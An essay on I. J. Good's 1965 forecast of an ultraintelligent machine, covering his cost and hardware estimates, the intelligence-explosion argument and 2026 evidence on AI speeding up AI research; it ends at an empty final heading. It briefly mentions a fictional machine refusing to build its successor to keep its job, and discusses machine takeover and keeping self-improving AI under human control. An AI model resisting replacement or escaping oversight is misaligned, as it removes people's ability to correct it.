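# I. J. Good's 1965 forecast of an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century

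## What Good predicted in 1965 and the reasoning behind it

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician Irving John Good (1916–2009) forecast that people would probably build an "ultraintelligent machine" before the end of the twentieth century. He meant a machine far more capable than any human at every kind of intellectual work. He expected it to design better machines than people could, leaving human intelligence far behind. He called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion", a term still in use. Nobody had built an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the century.

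Good came to the subject from codebreaking and probability. In a curriculum vitae, Good (2004) described himself as the main statistician under the computing pioneer Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. He also listed a few weeks as a consultant to IBM in 1958 and 1959, working on information retrieval and on an evaluation of the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network. The 1965 paper discusses both subjects at length. Good was also an early Bayesian. According to Cox (2013), in *Good, Irving John [Jack]*, he developed the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief, which must be consistent with that person's other beliefs.

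Good published the paper in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*, while he held a research fellowship at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. The forecast grew out of talks he had given at a conference in Los Angeles in October 1962 and to a meeting of electrical engineers in January 1963. He finished a first draft in April 1963, when he was a consultant to the Institute for Defense Analysis in the United States, and amended it slightly in May 1964. He was therefore reasoning from the computers of 1963 and allowing about thirty-seven years for the machine to be built.

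### The wording of the forecast

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A machine that beat every grandmaster at chess but did nothing else would not qualify. Neither would human-level AI, which matches people across intellectual work but does not far surpass the best of them. Good thought the engineering gap between human-level AI and ultraintelligence was small. He wrote that if people could build a machine with ordinary human attainments, it was "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money, but he gave no reason for that figure.

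In one sentence of the paper's Conclusions, Good called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century and "that it will be the last invention that man need make", because it would lead to an intelligence explosion.

That sentence joins two claims, and "more probable than not" could apply to them jointly or separately. If it applies jointly, the chance that the machine arrives in time, multiplied by the chance that it is the last necessary invention if it does arrive, must exceed one half. If the second chance were 0.8, the first would have to be above 0.625. If Good meant that each claim separately is more probable than not, he committed himself to much less, since two claims with a probability of 0.51 each can have a joint probability as low as 0.02.

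Good may not have seen much difference between the two readings. Earlier in the paper he wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow once the machine existed, and on that view nearly all the doubt is about whether anyone builds it by the deadline. But he added in the same passage that the machine is the last invention people need make only if it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The Conclusions omit this condition, which makes the forecast there bolder than the argument in the body of the paper.

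Good's phrase "more probable than not" implies only a probability above one half, so it fits a belief of 51% as well as one of 95%. He was probably not being careless in choosing so vague a phrase. He held that degrees of belief are only "partially ordered", meaning that a person can often say which of two propositions is more probable, but not always, and need not have an exact number for either. By that theory, saying that the machine was more likely to arrive than not was a proper way to state a belief. He also labelled the whole list of conclusions "primarily the opinions of the writer", and added that they could hardly be anything else at such an early date.

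### A machine on the scale of the brain

Good acknowledged that he had no blueprint for an ultraintelligent machine. He started from the human brain and considered what a machine would need to compete with it. He estimated that the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal each other). He took neuron count seriously enough as a measure of intelligence to remark that some whales might be ultraintelligent, since a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a person's.

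Good wrote that large computers would "surely" reach a billion pulses per second by 1980, and that they were likely to end up with a speed advantage over the brain of about a million. These figures imply that a neuron manages around a thousand pulses per second. But the brain's neurons all work at once, while a conventional computer of the time did more or less one thing after another. Five billion neurons divided by a speed advantage of a million leaves the computer 5,000 times short, even if each neuron counts as a single simple element and its thousands of synapses are ignored. Good did not print this calculation, but he concluded from the same numbers that an ultraintelligent machine would probably need to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working at the same time as neurons do.

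Good then qualified this conclusion. Because neurons are unreliable, the brain must spend part of its activity on redundancy, and a machine with reliable components might need far fewer operations. He therefore thought it "just possible" that a conventional design would be enough, but he still preferred an ultraparallel one for two reasons. First, a machine wastes money if most of its components are idle at any moment. Second, he thought human recall, which finds a memory from a few partial clues, was the nearest thing to magic in the brain, and that neurons are much too slow to do it by checking memories one by one. For example, a vocabulary of 30,000 words contains about 450 million pairs, each with its own strength of association, and he judged it hardly practicable to keep them all immediately accessible in a machine that was not ultraparallel.

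The large number of units made them hard to connect to each other, so Good suggested giving many of them a tiny short-range radio transmitter and receiver. Two units would be connected if they were tuned to nearly the same frequency, and closer tuning would make the connection stronger. The machine would learn by improving the tuning.

### Why Good chose a neural net

The machine would have to handle ordinary language with ease so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. Language involves meaning, and in 1963 nobody had a theory of meaning that an engineer could build from. One approach was to invent a "canonical language" in which every statement had a single standard form. Good thought this extremely difficult, perhaps logically impossible, "or perhaps it would require an ultraintelligent machine to do it!" It would require solving all the problems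 of semantics first.

Good proposed to get around these difficulties with a very large artificial neural net, which would learn from experience by positive and negative reinforcement and be taught much like a child. In his learning rule, each artificial synapse has one of a fixed set of strengths. When a synapse contributes successfully to the firing or inhibition of an artificial neuron, it has a small probability of moving up one step, and when it goes unused for long enough, it has a small probability of moving down one. The probabilities have to be small, or the strengths would change too fast for the machine to be useful. The designers would still have to choose the net's parameters correctly and give it something like senses and limbs, but they could leave most of semantics to the net.

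Much of the forecast's plausibility depends on shifting the hardest part of the work from the designers to the machine's education. Good supported this idea with what he called the subassembly theory. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that a thought is a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons active together for around half a second. Good added subassemblies, smaller and more densely connected groups that stay active after the assembly breaks up, typically for about ten seconds. In this theory, two ideas are associated when their assemblies share subassemblies. Physically, the meaning of a statement is the set of subassemblies that it leaves active and that influence which thoughts come next.

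Good expected a brain, or a machine, to store meanings because this would save space. If people could word every proposition in 100 different ways, and the brain stored each wording separately, it would need 100 times as much room for the statements. It would need 10,000 times as much for the associations, because each associated pair of propositions would become 100 × 100 pairs of wordings. Good called the 100 a pure guess, but for any number, the saving on associations, which recall depends on, is the square of the saving on statements.

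The theory gives some reason to think that a learning net is the right kind of machine, but no reason to expect one by a particular year. Good used it to account for dreams, flashes of inspiration and some people's ability to recite hundreds of digits of pi. These are explanations after the fact, and he presented the theory as at most an "intuitive justification" for believing that a net could learn semantics. He also acknowledged unsolved problems. A person can see that "ferry" goes with "fare" as "bus" does, without ever having met "ferry" and "fare" together, because ferries and buses are both vehicles. A net would need some way to form the general idea of a vehicle from particular cases. Good conjectured that an active assembly slightly activates its close associates until a new assembly forms to represent the group, but he listed making this work among the most vital problems of the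 design.

In the same part of the paper, Good also discussed how difficult the machine would be to build. He thought that a baby's ability to become familiar with the world was more remarkable than any later part of its intellectual development. If so, he wrote, most of the struggle would be to build a machine as intelligent as an ape. He also thought that money and complexity could substitute for clever design. A well-designed machine with a billion components might be educated to ultraintelligence, and so might a much more carelessly designed one with ten trillion.

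### The money

Good expected the first machine to be extremely expensive, so he asked what it would be worth. The economist C. F. Carter had estimated that his fellow economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. Good turned this into a unit, the keynes, and suggested that it "might not be extravagant" to value an ultraintelligent machine at a megakeynes, or a million keynes.

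Good estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost $100 billion, at $10 per artificial neuron. That implies ten billion neurons, twice his figure for the cortex alone. He doubted that more than a millikeynes, or £100 million, would be available, and thought even that might be hard to raise before the machine was built. Good used both dollars and pounds, so the table converts at the fixed rate of the time, $2.80 to the pound.

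| Item | Pounds | Keynes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most money Good expected anyone to put up | 100 million | 0.001 |
| Artificial neurons for a whole brain | about 36,000 million | about 0.36 |
| Value of J. M. Keynes to the world | 100,000 million or more | 1 |
| Value of an ultraintelligent machine | 10^17 | 1,000,000 |

An expense is worthwhile, on average, when the chance of success multiplied by the value of success exceeds the cost. If a millikeynes (10^8) is spent on a prize of a megakeynes (10^17), the break-even chance is one in a billion. Even at the price of a whole artificial brain, it is only about one in three million.

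Good does not derive the megakeynes in the paper, and he noted that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant. He left that doubt out of his calculation, where it makes a large difference. Let *q* be the chance that a successful machine is as harmful as Good hoped it would be beneficial. The average value of success then falls from a megakeynes to (1 − 2*q*) megakeynes. If *q* is one quarter, the break-even chance only doubles, to two in a billion. If *q* is one half or more, no chance of success justifies spending anything, whatever the neurons cost.

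Even with the sign settled, the calculation shows only whether an attempt is worth making, not whether it will succeed. A lottery ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning can be a good buy if the prize is large enough, but the buyer should still expect to lose. Good's forecast requires a probability above one half, which is five hundred million times the break-even figure, so he has to support it with a separate argument.

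If anything, Good's cost figures weaken his forecast. A millikeynes, about $280 million, would have bought 28 million artificial neurons at ten dollars each, or one for about every 360 in the whole brain. That would have been enough to meet his guess, in the Conclusions, that a machine would need "millions of units" working in parallel to compete with the brain at recall. But his well-designed machine had a billion components, which at the same price would cost about 36 times what he expected anyone to pay. He never reconciled these numbers. Either components had to become much cheaper, or someone had to pay much more than he expected.

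### Where the date comes from

Good explained how the funding might come about, and his explanation is the closest thing in the paper to a schedule. Until the machine existed, he expected the best intellectual feats to come from people and computers working in very close partnership, with the computer supplying speed and accuracy and the person supplying imagination. He thought a chess player could already use a computer quite effectively in this way. By about 1980, Good wrote, the feats of such partnerships were "likely to encourage the donation of large grants for further development". That would leave twenty years before the end of the century to design, build and educate the machine.

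Good did not say why twenty years should be enough. The paper contains no calculation of the date, either in the pages on cost and hardware or in the long middle sections on communication, document retrieval, the estimation of probabilities and the neural theory. Those middle sections contain plenty of mathematics, but none of it concerns how fast anything improves. The one worked example of quantitative neural theory puts a limit on the number of inhibitory synapses a neuron can have, and Good warned that it was even more speculative than the rest.

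The middle sections contain much uncertainty that should have widened any estimate. Good admitted that nobody knew which parameter values a neural net needs to behave intelligently, and that without advances in theory the amount of experimentation "might be prohibitive". His two figures for the size of the machine, a billion components with good design and ten trillion with careless design, differ by a factor of 10,000. If, for illustration, the price of a component halved every two years, it would take about 27 years to fall by that factor, which is most of the time between his draft and the end of the century.

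Good held that a probability is a degree of belief, which can rest on general knowledge and experience instead of a derivation, and he had worked with computers since the 1940s. His beliefs still had to be consistent with one another. In his account, the partnerships had to impress by about 1980, the grants had to follow, the designers had to find a net that worked, and the net's education had to succeed. If those four steps were independent and equally probable, each would need a probability of more than 0.84 for the whole chain to be more probable than not. Good's own words for the steps are mostly weaker than that. He wrote that the feats were "likely" to bring in the grants and that the net "might be capable" of learning semantics. However, the steps are not really independent, since success at one would make the next easier, and he allowed that the first machine might not use a vast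 neural net at all, so the forecast could come true in other ways. He could therefore consistently hold a probability above one half, though he did not show how he had reached it.

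## The argument for an intelligence explosion

Good gave hardly any argument for his date, but he did give one for what would happen once the machine existed. It takes up two sentences of the 1965 paper. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any person can.
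4. So there will be an intelligence explosion, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Step 1 is true by definition, step 2 is hard to deny, and step 3 follows from them. Step 4 needs more support than Good gave it.

### Better than people, or better than itself

An explosion requires a machine that can design something better than itself, but step 3 implies only that the machine can design something better than people can. Suppose intelligence can be scored on a scale, the first machine scores 150, and the best machine people could ever design would score 120. The best machine the first machine can design might then score 130. That would be better than any human design but worse than the first machine, so the process would end there.

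The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, closed this gap by adding the condition "if it is itself designed by humans". This rules out the example, in which people could not have designed the machine that scores 150. If people designed the first machine, M, then the best machine they can design is at least as good as M. Because M is a better designer than people, it can design a machine better than the best one they can design, and therefore better than M itself. The same reasoning applies to M's successor, as long as a more intelligent machine is always a better designer.

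Good compared the machine with any one man, however clever, but many people would design it together over many years. A machine that designs better than each of them might still design worse than all of them together. Running many copies of the machine would solve this if copies were cheap, as copies of software are. An artificial brain at ten dollars a neuron would have been expensive to copy.

The argument also depends on the machine using its ability to design better machines. Good mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to do so because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, whereas Chalmers claimed only that it will happen if no "defeater" intervenes. His defeaters include unwillingness, disasters and deliberate prevention.

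### From one improvement to a runaway

With Chalmers's condition added, the argument yields a series of machines, each better than the one before. This need not be an explosion, because the machines could keep improving without ever passing a fixed ceiling. If the first redesign brings a gain of *g* and each later one brings *r* times the previous gain, the total gain after *n* redesigns is *g*(1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹). This total never exceeds *g*/(1 − *r*) if *r* is below 1, but grows without limit if *r* is 1 or more.

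| *r* | Total gain after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.94*g* | 2.00*g* | 2*g* |
| 0.9 | 4.10*g* | 6.51*g* | 10*g* |
| 1 | 5*g* | 10*g* | none |
| 1.5 | 13.2*g* | 113*g* | none |

Chalmers himself described the case of *r* = 0.5, in which a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even compounded forever, these increases total about 21%, which is too little to leave human intelligence far behind.

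To rule this out, Chalmers needed to assume that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He called this a proportionality thesis and considered it the most crucial assumption in the argument. He thought it needed to hold only for one class of systems and for a limited number of rounds, say 100, provided that those rounds were enough to reach superintelligence. A ceiling therefore refutes Good only if it is low. If *r* stayed at 1.5 for ten rounds and then fell to zero, the total gain would still be 113 times the first.

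The value of *r* does not determine how quickly the gains arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) illustrated this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged after a delay. With the same multiplication factor and no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, a machine that has to wait for a new chip factory before each redesign would improve slowly, while one that can rewrite its own software could improve much faster. But speed cannot make up for a low *r*. If the first redesign took two years and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many redesigns would fit into four years, but with *r* = 0.5 their total gain would be only twice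 the first gain.

The value of *r* also depends on how ability is measured. If a machine's ability doubles every round, *r* is 2 when ability is counted directly and 1 when it is counted in doublings. Chalmers accepted that a change of scale can make the argument fail, and restricted it to measures that fit ordinary judgements of what counts as far more intelligent.

### Do the returns diminish?

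The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the case for an explosion "rests on undersupported growth assumptions". *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, an online digest of the paper, lists five reasons for doubt. One is that prolonged exponential or faster growth is an extraordinary claim, and deserves very little credence without many excellent reasons for it. Another is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Spending on drug and agricultural research has brought rapidly diminishing returns, and Thorstad expects the same of AI.

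Yudkowsky set out a severe version of this objection, which he called the "intelligence fizzle". In many computing problems, equal steps in performance require exponentially more work, so *w* units of work bring a return of only log *w*. With logarithms to base 10, a machine that puts a million units of work into improving itself gets a return of 6. Adding those 6 units to its effort raises the return by less than three millionths of a unit, so *r* is in effect close to zero.

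Against this, Yudkowsky argued that human evolution did not need exponentially more selection to produce each substantial gain in mental ability. He also pointed out that no past invention, from agriculture to the computer, allowed people to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could use its gains to do that. He admitted that his short version of the evolutionary argument was "incredibly oversimplified" and did not claim to know the value of the returns. He mainly proposed that each side write down its assumed return curves, so that historical evidence could rule some of them out.

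The reinvestment argument weakens the comparison with drug research. A new drug does not make the next team of chemists more capable, so that field shows how fast ideas run out when discoveries don't add to the research effort. In AI, each improvement does add to it. Whether progress speeds up therefore depends on whether AI adds to the research effort faster than research gets harder. Suppose that each doubling of AI ability doubles the amount of research done. If the next doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last, progress speeds up, and if it takes more, progress slows down. Thorstad's examples are good evidence that research gets harder, but they do not show that it gets harder faster than AI could add to the effort.

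### AI speeding up AI research in 2026

By 2026, AI systems were doing enough AI research that people were trying to measure the feedback. These systems were not ultraintelligent, but the argument may not require ultraintelligence. Chalmers noted that the process could in principle start below human level, and that a narrower ability such as programming could replace intelligence in the argument, if having more of that ability makes a system better at creating systems that also have it.

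The most direct evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an outside evaluator of AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, a leading AI developer, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. Their main measure, a combined index of benchmark scores, gave 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When they included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

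Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR reported no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

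Only the progress that AI itself adds counts as feedback, so the doubling does not mean that *r* = 2. Before AI helped much, each year's gain was already about as large as the last, which looks like *r* = 1. But there was almost no feedback then, because companies kept up the pace by hiring more people and buying more chips. On METR's central figures, if the old pace was one unit a year, the new pace is two, and AI accounts for about 0.8 of the extra unit. This is only one step, so estimating *r* would require knowing whether the improved models add more than 0.8 next time, with people and chips held fixed.

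Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much help researchers would need to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on its training computing power as well as its algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress on their own. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter equally, using a simple formula in which progress varies with the square root of each. If computing power for experiments stays fixed, labour has to rise by the square of 2 to 3, or about 4 to 9 times. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, she put the figure needed by late 2026 at about 10. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

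These numbers suggest that AI was already multiplying researchers' work several times over, which supports Good's argument, but also that most of that gain is lost before it reaches the final product. On Cotra's formula, another tenfold increase in labour would speed up the search for algorithms only about 3.2 times, even before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. The formula is also optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that labour can always substitute for computing power. If every experiment needed a fixed amount of computing, extra labour would achieve nothing once the chips were fully occupied, and *r* would fall to zero.

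There is some evidence against such a strict limit, at least between coding and the rest of a researcher's job. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging 8 times as much code a day as before AI, according to METR's *Notes*. If coding had taken half of people's time and the other half were a strict bottleneck, code output could at most have doubled, according to the discussion of Thomas Kwa's essay on that figure. An eightfold rise suggests that people can substitute coding for other work, unless much of the extra code is of little use. It does not settle whether they can do without more chips.

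A second body of evidence is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) uses these figures to plot the results of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The logarithmic measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

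The change in slope is striking, but more than one cause could explain it. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) offered an explanation that involves no feedback from AI. gw suggested that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, using computing power that had built up in the meantime. gw presented this as the hypothesis to beat, without claiming to know it was true. If this is right, the slope would be just as steep with *r* at zero, and it should flatten once OpenAI has caught up.

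Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code (Jared Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). The sharp break in OpenAI's loss data does not appear in two broader capability indices. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

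AI progress has also sped up before for reasons other than AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress accelerated on three of four measures around the arrival of "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers had begun to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer. New techniques like these can speed up progress once without making the next technique easier to find.

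As of 2026, the evidence indicates that AI helps significantly to make better AI, which is the first step in Good's loop. It does not yet show that the gains sustain themselves.

### The 1959 version and its critical size

Good first presented the argument in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, which the company printed the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He wrote that once a machine was "good enough", say at a cost of $100 million, people could use it to design a better one, and "at this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He predicted that machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and that nobody would need to work. The lecture did not require ultraintelligence or specify how good the machine had to be, whereas the 1965 definition set a clearer but much higher standard.

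In the lecture, Good also made a claim about timing that he did not repeat in the 1965 passage. He thought it probable that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size". If so, people would go from poor machines to large numbers of excellent ones after "only a very short transition period". He considered it especially important to simulate intelligence on general-purpose computers, because the early results would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

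Good turned out to be wrong that machines would be of little use below a critical size. People found AI systems useful for translation, search and programming long before any system matched a person across intellectual work, and those systems improved over years through successive public releases. This transition is much closer to the long one Good hoped for than to the short one he expected.

A machine can be useful without being able to sustain its own improvement. Runaway improvement begins when *r* reaches 1, and decades of useful AI below that threshold would not prove that the threshold doesn't exist or guarantee that AI would cross it gradually. The reaction in Fermi's pile levelled off each time his team pulled the control rod out a little further, until the last time, when it kept growing.

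### Bowden's objection

In August 1962 B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good thought this showed that highly intelligent people could overlook the intelligence explosion. He agreed that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be uneconomical, but guessed that one costing twice as much might be ultraintelligent.

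A better reply draws on Chalmers, who calls a method of producing intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent results. Machine learning is extendible because designers can improve a program's learning rule or train it for longer, whereas parents have no easy way to make ordinary reproduction produce more intelligent children.

The distinction also shows where Good's answer could fail. Chalmers thought that emulating a brain neuron by neuron was not clearly an extendible method, because past a certain point a better emulation is only a more faithful copy. Doubling the money might then buy two ordinary minds, or one that runs faster. Good's answer works better for the neural net he preferred, which was meant to learn its abilities rather than copy them from a particular brain.

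### Danger and control

Good opened the 1965 paper with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He expected such machines to create social problems, but thought they might solve these as well as the ones "created by microbes and men". He raised the danger in his proviso that the machine be "docile enough" to explain how to control it. Later writers often drop this condition. Chalmers and Yudkowsky, for example, both end their quotations of the explosion passage just before it.

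The proviso is odd as a safety plan because the machine would already have to be cooperative for people to learn from it how to control it. In his 1959 lecture, Good had placed the responsibility earlier, with the machine's designers. He said that whether the outcome was Utopia or "the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. He did not explain how to do that.

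Neither version covers the machine's successors, although the explosion is a series of such successors. If each redesign had a 99% chance of preserving docility, independently of the others, the chance that docility lasted through 100 redesigns would be about 37%. Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, takes a stricter position than Good did. He writes that, given how uncertain researchers are about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

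Good became more pessimistic. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat reports the evidence in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He submitted one, written playfully in the third person, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. After Good's death, his longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave Barrat a copy.

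In the passage Barrat quotes, Good recalled the opening sentence of the 1965 paper and described it as his words during the Cold War. He wrote that "he now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He added that "because of international competition, we cannot prevent the machines from taking over", and that he thought "we are lemmings".

Pendleton remembered Good changing his mind about the intelligence explosion, but in what Good wrote, he changed his mind only about whether people would survive it, and he only "suspects" that they would not. He did not retract the argument that machines would design better machines, and his fear of a takeover makes little sense without very capable ones. He had already mentioned extermination in 1959, but his reason in 1998 was new. He now thought the outcome depended on rival countries, none of which could risk stopping, rather than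 on whether the machine was docile, as he had written in 1965.

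## How the forecast failed, and which of its parts held up

Between 1959 and 1970 Good made four dated predictions about intelligent machines, and the 1965 forecast was the third. The target changed each time, and none of the predictions came true by its date. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, quotes all four.

| Year | What Good forecast | When | Outcome |
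| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | About 1972 to 1989, if within 100 years at all | None by 1989 |
| 1962 | A machine that designs its successor and sets off explosive progress in science | 1978 | None by 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | By the end of 2000, more probably than not | None by 2000 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, plus or minus 10 years | None by 2004 |

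The 1959 range comes from a guess of "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. The guess applied only if someone built the brain within 100 years, which Good thought "odds on". His range was decades too early if someone builds it by 2059, and otherwise the event he thought odds on will not have happened. "Really useful" is vague, and by 1986 the Digital Equipment Corporation was saving an estimated $40 million a year with R1, a program that configured orders for its computers. But R1 did only that one job and was a long way from an artificial brain.

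In 1962 Good named a single year and a price of 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or about $500 million, with a range of $50 million to $5 billion. In 2026 money the range is roughly $0.5 billion to $55 billion, which several companies could afford. He thought the main problem was to match the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A baby's intelligence would then cost many times more than the lizard's, and a baby Newton's only a small percentage more than an ordinary baby's. By the 1965 paper, he thought the hard part was to match the intelligence of an ape.

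Good's estimates of the time remaining grew from 16 years in 1962 to 24 years in 1970. The 1970 estimate comes from *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), in which he also suggested founding an association to deal with the machine's dangers. That estimate is consistent with the 1965 forecast. If "plus or minus 10" meant the standard deviation of a normal distribution, he gave the machine about a 3 in 4 chance of arriving by the end of 2000, and about a 1 in 2,000 chance of taking until December 2026 or later.

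### AI in 2000

AI's most famous success by the end of the century was IBM's Deep Blue, which had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 but could do nothing else. Other programs took dictation, read the amounts on bank cheques and produced rough translations of web pages. None of these programs could hold an open-ended conversation or learn a new subject from a teacher's explanations, as Good's machine would have to do.

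### Speed, neurons and money

Good wrote that large computers would "surely" reach a billion pulses per second by 1980. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of that time, ran at 80 million cycles per second, about a twelfth of his figure. AMD and Intel released the first gigahertz processors for personal computers in March 2000, twenty years after the date he gave.

He predicted the speed of individual components more accurately. In 1959 he thought electronic units might be a million times as fast as neurons within ten years, and by the late 1960s the fastest logic gates switched in about a nanosecond. But a signal has to pass through many gates in each computer cycle, so complete machines were much slower than their parts.

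Good underestimated the number of neurons in the brain. Modern counts put it at about 86 billion, compared with the ten billion implied by his cost estimate, and about 16 billion of these are in the cerebral cortex, three times his figure of five billion. At ten dollars each, artificial neurons for a whole brain would have cost $860 billion instead of $100 billion. This error was large, but smaller than the uncertainty he had admitted, since his estimates of the machine's size ranged from a billion to ten trillion components.

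Good's price for an artificial brain, $100 billion in the early 1960s, is a little over $1 trillion in 2026 money. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned more than $600 billion of capital investment that year, mostly in computing for AI. At that rate, the four companies would spend Good's price in less than two years, although their money pays for data centres that serve many customers, not for a single machine. Good had doubted that more than £100 million, about $3 billion in 2026 money, would be available.

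Good was closer to right about what would attract money. He expected impressive feats by people and computers working together to bring in large grants from about 1980. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT similarly attracted money after its release in November 2022, but this was four decades later than he expected, and the money came mostly from companies and investors hoping for a profit.

### The design

Good's description of the machine has held up much better than his date. The leading AI systems of 2026 are very large artificial neural nets with high linguistic ability. They translate, write prose and poetry at high speed, and usually recognise the same meaning in different wordings. As he hoped, their designers did not have to solve the problems of semantics first. Good also expected the net to have a conventional computer and an information-retrieval system "at its beck and call", and language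 models now run programs and search the web.

He was also right about parallel working. Clock rates have risen only five- or sixfold since 2000, and most of the growth in computing power has come from doing more operations at once. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip widely used for AI, contains nearly 17,000 basic arithmetic units. Sixty H100s contain more than a million, and developers train their largest models on tens of thousands of chips.

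The learning process is less like what Good described. He imagined educating the machine like a child, through reward and punishment, and thought that a robot body would help. Today, developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and use reinforcement afterwards. Good's rule occasionally moves the strength of a connection up or down one step on a fixed scale, whereas modern training calculates which small change to each connection would reduce the error and adjusts them all together.

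Good suggested linking artificial neurons by radio, because a physical neuron with thousands of connections would otherwise need thousands of wires. Nobody built a large net this way. In today's nets, a neuron is a number that a chip calculates and the strength of a connection is a number in memory, so an extra connection takes more memory but no extra wire. Good had said only that radio might be useful, so his forecast did not depend on it.

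Abilities also arrived in a different order from the one Good expected in 1962. He expected an artificial lizard to come first, and thought it would be "totally unable to play draughts". But the program Chinook won a world title at draughts in 1994, when no robot could move through its surroundings as well as a lizard.

### Too little computing power

The fastest computer at the end of 2000, IBM's ASCI White, performed about 5 trillion arithmetic operations per second. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020 that was far from ultraintelligent, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, which would have taken ASCI White about 2,000 years. Developers have since learned to reach the same ability with much less computing, but they did so through experiments on machines far more powerful than ASCI White.

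Some of this shortage was visible in 1965. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had written in 1963 that simulated nerve nets contained at most a few thousand neurons, while the brain had about ten billion. If "a few thousand" means 3,000, the nets would have had to grow by a factor of about three million, or nearly 22 doublings, to match the brain.

Knowing how long those doublings would take was much harder. In April 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore noted that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. At that rate, a gap of 22 doublings in 1963 would close in about 1985, well before Good's deadline. In 1975 Moore predicted a slowdown to one doubling every two years. With 12 of the 22 doublings done by then, the other ten would take until about 1995, still before the deadline. Based on component counts alone, a careful forecaster in 1965 could therefore have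 found Good's date reasonable. Shannon had said in 1961 that the hardware would probably be available if someone solved the theoretical problem within a few years.

### No way to train a large net

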